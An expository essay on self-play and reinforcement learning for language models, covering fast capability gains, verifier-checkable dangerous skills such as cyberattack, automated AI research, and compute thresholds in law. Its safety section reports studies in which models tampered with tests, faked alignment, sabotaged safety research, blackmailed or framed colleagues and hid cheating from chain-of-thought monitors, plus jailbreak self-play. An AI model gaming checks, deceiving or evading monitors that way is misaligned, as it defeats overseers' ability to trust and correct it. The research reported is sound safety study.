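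In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate because one team, using a simple design and no human games, had passed centuries of accumulated human skill in three days. Human data hadn't kept the program near the human level, and DeepMind hadn't needed components from a wider economy of AI companies. If general intelligence worked the same way, a project that found the right method might pass through the human range before anyone else could react.

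Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that Go is one narrow task. He added that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that nobody thought those tools were close to a general mind. He considered AlphaGo Zero another valuable tool of this kind and doubted that it was among the last needed to build a general mind.

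Events have supported Yudkowsky's view that AI can improve quickly within a domain. R1-Zero's rise on AIME took about eight days on 512 chips, whereas pretraining a new flagship model usually takes months. The improvement was fairly gradual when plotted against compute, as AlphaGo Zero's was, but a developer can use that much compute in a week, so progress that looks smooth to the people running the experiment can look sudden to everyone else.

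Hanson's caution has held up better on the question of data. No system has become a capable general assistant through self-play from random weights. Cowsik and colleagues showed that self-play on random programs can teach patterns that carry over to real text, but their models were tiny and contained no factual knowledge. Every general reasoning model was first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson's expectation of many separate tools has held up less well, since one type of network and a handful of training methods now cover mathematics, programming, translation and much else.

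The first company to scale up reinforcement learning did not pull far ahead of the others. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares the companies' capability scores over time. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. Progress at both companies appears linear before the change and linear at a the faster rate after it. If reinforcement learning caused both changes, it produced a large, lasting increase in the rate of progress, but the method spread and neither company pulled far ahead.

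Pretraining can also produce unexpected capabilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more transformative ones at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky made the related point about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers can forecast the loss of a larger model and the score of a longer reinforcement learning run, but they can't reliably forecast what the new model will be able to do in either case.

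The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that self-play makes leaps more likely. Self-play can shorten the time between a new method and a large gain, especially on a task with a good verifier. OpenAI's largest reported jump in mathematics came from a model that combined both routes, and the company hasn't published how much each contributed.

AlphaGo Zero uses tree search to find stronger moves than its policy would choose alone, then trains the policy to imitate the search. In *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano hoped to do the same with human judgement. A person working with many copies of an AI assistant could answer harder questions than the assistant could alone, and training a new assistant to imitate those answers would start another round. If every round preserved the person's intentions, the final system would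 be both capable and trustworthy.

Using amplification to raise capability is now ordinary practice. DeepSeek followed the same structure in going from R1-Zero to R1, using a trained model's best reasoning as training data for the next. But in most of these loops the verifier is an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests. Their results show that amplification can raise scores, but not whether it can preserve anyone's intentions.

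### Dangerous skills that are cheap to check

A larger model tends to get better at nearly everything covered in its training text. Self-play and expert iteration bring the largest gains on skills that a computer can check, and some dangerous skills are much easier to check than others. Pachocki (2026) makes the general point in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

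| Skill | What a computer can check quickly | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Whether a program fails or a test system is breached | Whether an attack works against alert human defenders |
| AI research | Loss, benchmark scores and the speed of code | Whether an idea still works in a much larger model |
| Laboratory biology | Answers to written questions and some predictions from software | Whether an experiment works |
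| Persuasion | Ratings by other models | Whether real people change their minds or behaviour |

Computer security is the clearest case, because a practice system can record automatically whether an attempt succeeded, and developers can reset it and run thousands of copies at once. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the length of the security tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By September 2026, Pachocki was describing models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems.

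The same checks help defenders. A model that practises finding flaws can also practise repairing them, using a test suite to confirm that the repaired program still works. But finding a flaw takes one success, while defending a large network means repairing many machines owned by different people, and training can't speed up all of that work.

In biology, checking a model's answer often requires a physical experiment. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments in parallel, each lasting a week, would need almost 850 years to match the number of chess games that AlphaZero played in training. Nobody would need that many experiments for a single skill, but the difference in speed shows why a method built for Go doesn't transfer directly to a laboratory. Software that predicts the result of an experiment is faster, but a model trained against it may learn to exploit the software's errors.

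Slow checking gives only limited protection. The AI Security Institute's report also found that models gave better troubleshooting advice on laboratory experiments than experts with PhDs. Models can learn this kind of knowledge from text, so a developer could raise biological risk through pretraining, without a training loop that runs laboratory experiments. A model that learns to plan, notice errors and persist from mathematics and programming may also use those habits in chemistry or biology, although the evidence from small models is uneven.

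Because the gains are uneven across tasks, overall scores are a poor guide to risk. Two models may have the same average score, one because it has broad knowledge and the other because it does exceptionally well on tasks that can be checked automatically. The second may be far more dangerous in computer security but no more dangerous in biology. A limit based only on pretraining loss could miss this difference, as could a legal threshold based on training compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) favours limits on loss, but lists as a weakness that they don't account for advances outside pretraining.

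### When models do AI research

AI research resembles the loop that trains a model, in that a researcher proposes a change, tests it and keeps what works. Many results are easy to check. For example, researchers can measure the loss of a training run or time new code to see whether it is faster. Models that do this research can speed up gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, since they may find better methods for each.

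OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Automated tests can check much of that code, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain where the agents succeed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

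METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

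The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be greatest where this kind of training already works best.

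The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. It looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when AI agents weren't good enough to have sped up research much, so it may be the same gain from scaling up reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, it is a one-time gain from a new training method, whereas a gain from AI research assistants could grow as the assistants improve.

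Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the whole chain. As a simplified example, suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain $g$ times as large. The total is then

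$$1+g+g^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-g}\qquad(g<1)$$

With $g=0.5$, the feedback doubles the original gain, and with $g=0.9$ it multiplies it by ten. At $g=1$ or above, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it. Small changes in $g$ near 1 change the total a lot, which helps explain why people who agree on the present speed-up can disagree strongly about what follows.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make full automation of AI research seem closer, but treats them as weaker evidence that progress would then accelerate without end. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power blocks any gain from more labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, because some ideas work only at a large scale and can be tested only with large training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more weight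 to METR's failure to find any bottleneck, and warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, may be less than a year away.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

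A system at the human level could surpass that level through recursive improvement, greater scale, a new kind of algorithm or work in very large groups of agents. Self-generated data could help with several of these at once. For example, agents in a group could supply one another with opponents, problems and criticism, although they would still need some outside check on whether their work was right.

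### A billion-dollar bet, and what could stall it

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026 to pursue this approach. The company aims to build superintelligence, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is committed to using reinforcement learning to do so. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The cofounders it added by September include three of Silver's AlphaStar colleagues, among them Wojciech Czarnecki, who proposed that real games are shaped like spinning tops.

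The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, and the team has unusual experience with it, but neither is evidence that the method will work outside games. A company that trains its systems mainly on experience also has to find an environment and a verifier, both of which AlphaZero got from the rules of chess.

For most useful work, somebody has to build both the environment and the verifier. Practice at office work might need working email, realistic documents, colleagues who respond sensibly and a reliable test of whether the job was done well. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year. Models can now write some environments, which reduces the cost, but their mistakes may end up in the task or its scoring, and more compute doesn't correct a verifier that rewards the wrong thing.

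Companies can also no longer scale up reinforcement learning much further without greatly raising the total cost of training. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110, but a second raises it to 200 and a third to 1,100. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. If the two stages now cost the same, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000.

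Ord's argument is about scaling present methods, and better methods could change the calculation. Khatri and colleagues' results show how much a technical correction can help. Ord's argument also helps explain why developers would return to pretraining once the two stages cost similar amounts. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly soon after Ord wrote.

Long tasks create a separate limit that more spending can't easily remove. R1-Zero needed 10,400 updates, each based on attempts by a recent version of the policy. If every attempt took eight hours and every update waited for the one before it, the run would last nine and a half years, however many chips the developer owned. Developers can overlap attempts with updates, but the policy then learns from answers written by older versions of itself. They can also award partial credit before a task is finished, but that requires judging unfinished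 work, which DeepSeek couldn't get a value model to do reliably.

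## Whether models trained this way are harder to align and oversee

Training on checked results makes a model better at a task, and it can also change how the model goes about the task. Some AI safety researchers expect this to make models harder to align (to give the aims their developers intend) and harder to oversee. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on human text ties a model to ways of acting that people have written about, while a reward for outcomes strengthens whatever earns the reward.
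2. The more of the training comes from self-generated data, the more the model's behaviour depends on the reward and the verifier.
3. If the verifier has gaps, the model learns to exploit them, and this habit spreads to situations unrelated to the original task.
4. Developers may not notice, because the data appear only during training and the model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts as it does.

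### What a reward for outcomes selects

Suppose a model writes programs that have to pass a set of tests. In 999 of 1,000 attempts it tries to solve the problem, and 20% of those attempts succeed. In the other attempt it tampers with the tests, which always works. A model that learned to imitate all 1,000 attempts would still tamper in about 1 of every 1,000 attempts.

Expert iteration keeps only the attempts that pass. Tampering passes five times as often as honest work, so each round multiplies its odds by five. If the model gets no better at solving the problems honestly, tampering rises from 0.1% of attempts to 0.5% after one round, 11% after three and 94% after six. On problems where honest attempts always pass, tampering has no advantage and stays at 0.1%. Training therefore favors tampering most on hard problems, which are the ones a good proposer supplies.

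A model that aims to help the user and one that aims only to pass the tests also earn the same reward on any task where both pass, so the reward on those tasks can't be used to tell them apart.

Imitation isn't a reliable source of good aims either, because people also write flattery, threats and lies. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with whatever the user believes. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, models that learned to imitate insecure computer code also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. The first step of the argument correctly describes what each method rewards, but it doesn't follow that a model trained only by imitation is safe.

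### When learned cheating spreads

The best-known evidence for the third step is a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real training environments, where those tricks worked.

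Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. When one model was asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit cheating in this case. The model still cheated, but it was no longer defying its instructions, and the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

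Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models and got mixed results, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most settings. Misbehaviour beyond this cheating was inconsistent. One small model framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase, and in one setting its misbehaviour fell.

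*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The experiment used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of their runs, and they became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. Inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour about as low as in models that had never cheated, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

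Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who only questioned the model before reinforcement learning would have expected the documents to work.

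In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov report almost no spread from cheating to broader misalignment. They gave Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B many programming environments and let the models discover ways to cheat for themselves. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reported success. It cheated more in unfamiliar environments too, but both models scored about zero on nearly all of Anthropic's misalignment tests. The exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training as well.

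| Study | Models | How the models learned about the tricks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Documents or prompts | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Trial and error | Almost none |

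The same two models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples. One possible explanation is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to associate cheating with bad character, while a model that picks up many separate tricks by trial and error may never form that association. A reader of the post also mentioned several unpublished attempts that had failed to produce wider misbehaviour, so published results may overstate how common it is.

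Together, these studies strongly support the claim that models learn to exploit gaps in a verifier. They also support the claim that the habit spreads only under some conditions, but nobody has established exactly what those conditions are. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning creates the habit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that it might already be latent in a model from pretraining or fine-tuning.

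### Safety drift in self-training models

A model can become less safe even if it never cheats. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models from Absolute Zero, the system in which one model writes programming tasks and solves them. After training on self-generated tasks that contained nothing explicitly harmful, the models gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 updates and tested the models every ten updates, safety declined gradually throughout.

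After self-training, a short round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another self-trained model, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't show that self-generated data caused the decline. Equally long training on human-written problems might have had the same effect. Several of the Absolute Zero models also started from base models, which have had little or no training in refusing harmful requests, so they had less of that behavior to lose.

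Agents can also drift without training. Learning from success seems to carry some risk whether the lessons go into a model's parameters or its notes. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model keep notes on strategies that had worked. Its parameters never changed, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then started offering refunds freely, and its safety score fell sharply. *SEABench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that improve without changing their parameters. They completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the original agents, but had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the originals.

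*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, November 2026) argues that a closed self-play loop can amplify small faults. For example, if unsafe reasoning happens to lead to a correct answer, training reinforces it. The paper proposes scoring individual reasoning steps and recording where all training data come from. It is mostly a research agenda and doesn't measure whether self-play makes models less safe.

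When no exact check exists, self-play and expert iteration rely on judges to score answers. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which the worse answer might appeal because of its length, formatting or tone. The models picked the better answer only 36–54% of the time on average. Explicit marking criteria raised this to 64–84%. A training loop that used these judges without criteria would often reward the worse answer, in a consistent pattern that a model could learn.

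### The "uh-oh moment"

The most widely quoted warning about self-play comes from the Absolute Zero experiments, in which a model based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". They reported that the model occasionally produced such reasoning and recommended research on safer training.

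One passage proves very little about the effects of self-play. Llama had already been trained on much human writing about machines that outwit people, so it might have produced a similar passage before self-play. The wording also fits the proposer's job of challenging the solver. To show that self-play was responsible, researchers would have to sample thousands of passages from the model before self-play, from the model after self-play, and from a version trained on human-written problems instead, then compare how often such statements appeared. They would also need to check whether the statements predicted the model's behaviour. The tests by Shao and colleagues are better evidence of a safety problem in Absolute Zero because they measured behaviour before and after training.

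### Why reinforcement learning may change a model less

Over short training runs, self-generated data can help preserve a model's tie to human text, contrary to the second step of the argument, which holds that such data loosen it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on worked answers from other sources, using each to teach a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal skill on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of its earlier ability.

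The reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, while training on outside answers can pull the model towards something it would almost never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. A model trained to imitate the answers of a reinforcement-learned model forgot no more than that model had, so the source of the data mattered more than the training method.

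*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. Models can forget to refuse harmful requests, so these results suggest that reinforcement learning should preserve safety training fairly well. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) supports this, reporting that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe.

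But a small change can still be harmful, and many small changes can add up. AlphaZero, for example, started with a random policy and ended up playing nothing like it. The experiments on forgetting are less reassuring about a loop that runs for months than about short runs.

The starting model also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a simulated user's satisfaction as the reward. Half of the users wanted approval for a harmful choice, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. Larger models encouraged harm less when playing a therapist, but exploited these users more when playing a general assistant or discussing politics. In the therapist setting, two base models behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models did little harm. The protection therefore came from earlier safety training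 rather than size.

This may help explain why some studies report safety drift while others report preserved safety. A model that almost never produces harmful answers gives reinforcement learning little harmful behaviour to strengthen. However, Eshuijs and colleagues sampled models' answers before training and couldn't reliably predict from them which models would become less safe.

### Self-play as safety training

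Self-play can also find weaknesses so that training can remove them. Developers usually do this in turns: testers collect prompts that make a model misbehave, and the developer then trains the model to resist them. By then, attackers may have moved on. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender:

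1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
2. The defender responds without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns a reward for safe responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite.

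The harmless requests matter because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt. The proof relies on the judge's definition of safe, and real training never quite reaches equilibrium.

The table shows how often disguised harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B. Both versions were also trained to imitate the original model's ordinary answers, which helped preserve their conversational ability.

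| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play also kept the attacks varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, but with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The defence is far from complete, since an automated attacker that could hold a longer conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. It may not hold against new attacks either. In the KataGo work, new attackers kept beating Go programs that had trained against earlier attacks. The method also produces a skilled attacker, which someone could turn on other models. Even so, these results are direct evidence that self-play isn't inherently bad for safety, and its effect depends heavily on what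 the game rewards.

### Data that appear during training

A developer can search a text corpus for dangerous material, remove documents and test the filters on samples before training starts. Nobody reads the whole corpus, but it stays the same while people study it. Self-generated data don't exist until training starts, and they depend on a policy that keeps changing. Shao and colleagues list this loss of control over the data as one feature that distinguishes self-evolving agents from ordinary fine-tuning.

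Training also produces far more text than people can read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers in training, and one person spending five minutes on each would need more than 200 working years to read them. When a model writes its own problems, the developer may not know in advance what the answers will be about. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, the proposer drifted into contorted statements later in the run, so an early inspection would have missed the change.

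In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers checked their training environments before the run and examined the model's attempts during it, making 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One environment revealed the names of its hidden tests, another contained the correct repair in the project's edit history, and a third included problems with no text. The checks before the run had missed these faults, and training a model to maximise its reward exposed them.

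Self-generated data are easier to inspect in some ways. Each attempt comes with a reward, so a developer can look first at answers that scored surprisingly well. Software can record every attempt, and another model can search the records for signs of cheating. But inspection works only if the developer sets it up before the run and stops training when a problem is found. Although an error in a corpus can be filtered out, one discovered late in a run may already have shaped the model.

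### How much the written reasoning reveals

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, which gives developers another way to catch misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, that is, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Rewarding the final answer doesn't require faithfulness, since a correct answer earns the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, an early sign that such training doesn't keep reasoning readable either.

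According to a research summary in *Of Chains and Gains* (October 2026), rewarding models for outcomes makes them more accurate without making their reasoning faithful. In one study it cites, models trained to reason were less likely to follow an error inserted into their written steps. This may improve accuracy, but it also suggests that their answers depend less on the text an overseer reads.

Models that cheat differ in how openly they do it. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, while Kimi cheated but never announced it. Golechha and colleagues saw one model reason towards an honest solution and then cheat. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy. Such a penalty may therefore make a model's reasoning less informative.

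OpenAI's measurements are more encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations, across 24 environments, of how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. More reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest runs tested.

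Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. It may leave out much of how a model reached an answer but still mention the one fact that matters, such as a plan to edit the tests. A model could in principle learn to hide such facts, but a separate OpenAI study found that current models struggle to control what their reasoning reveals, even when told that someone is monitoring them. Larger models have more control, while longer reasoning and additional training after pretraining both reduce it, so on this measure increasing model size is more worrying than either.

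These results may depend on how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning because that could make the reasoning less informative. A developer who rewarded reasoning for looking harmless might get very different results. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for future reasoning models as long as its safety strategy relies on them.

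### What legal compute thresholds count

Laws on advanced AI often use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. According to recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes compute used before release to enhance the model's capabilities, such as through pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The compute used for a model's own practice attempts should therefore count.

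California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law doesn't mention synthetic data separately, so it is less clear whether operations used to generate data outside a reinforcement learning run would count.

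Both laws therefore cover the loop on paper. Whether a small model would ever reach the thresholds is a matter of arithmetic. A model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on one. If it generates $G$ tokens and trains once on each, the loop uses

$$C\approx 2NG+6NG=8NG$$

Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter theorem prover made 6.3 million proof attempts before it overtook a much larger model. If each attempt had 4,000 tokens, the training loop used about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, or 0.014% of the European threshold. A loop 1,000 times as long would still reach only 14% of the threshold. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would add about 6% of the threshold.

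Large models can stay below the threshold too. The base model for R1-Zero uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations. Reinforcement learning added about 4% to the processor time. By this estimate, DeepSeek could have run roughly 50 times as much reinforcement learning before the total passed $10^{25}$ operations.

Distillation is even harder to catch. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models would take about $3\times10^{20}$ operations. The recital covers that computation but doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

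A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the largest models, but a poor way to find a small model that a long training loop has made dangerous at a particular skill. The European law partly remedies this by letting the Commission also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. To use that power, regulators would need to test what models can do, including in the narrow areas where automatic checking makes it easy to train for a long time.
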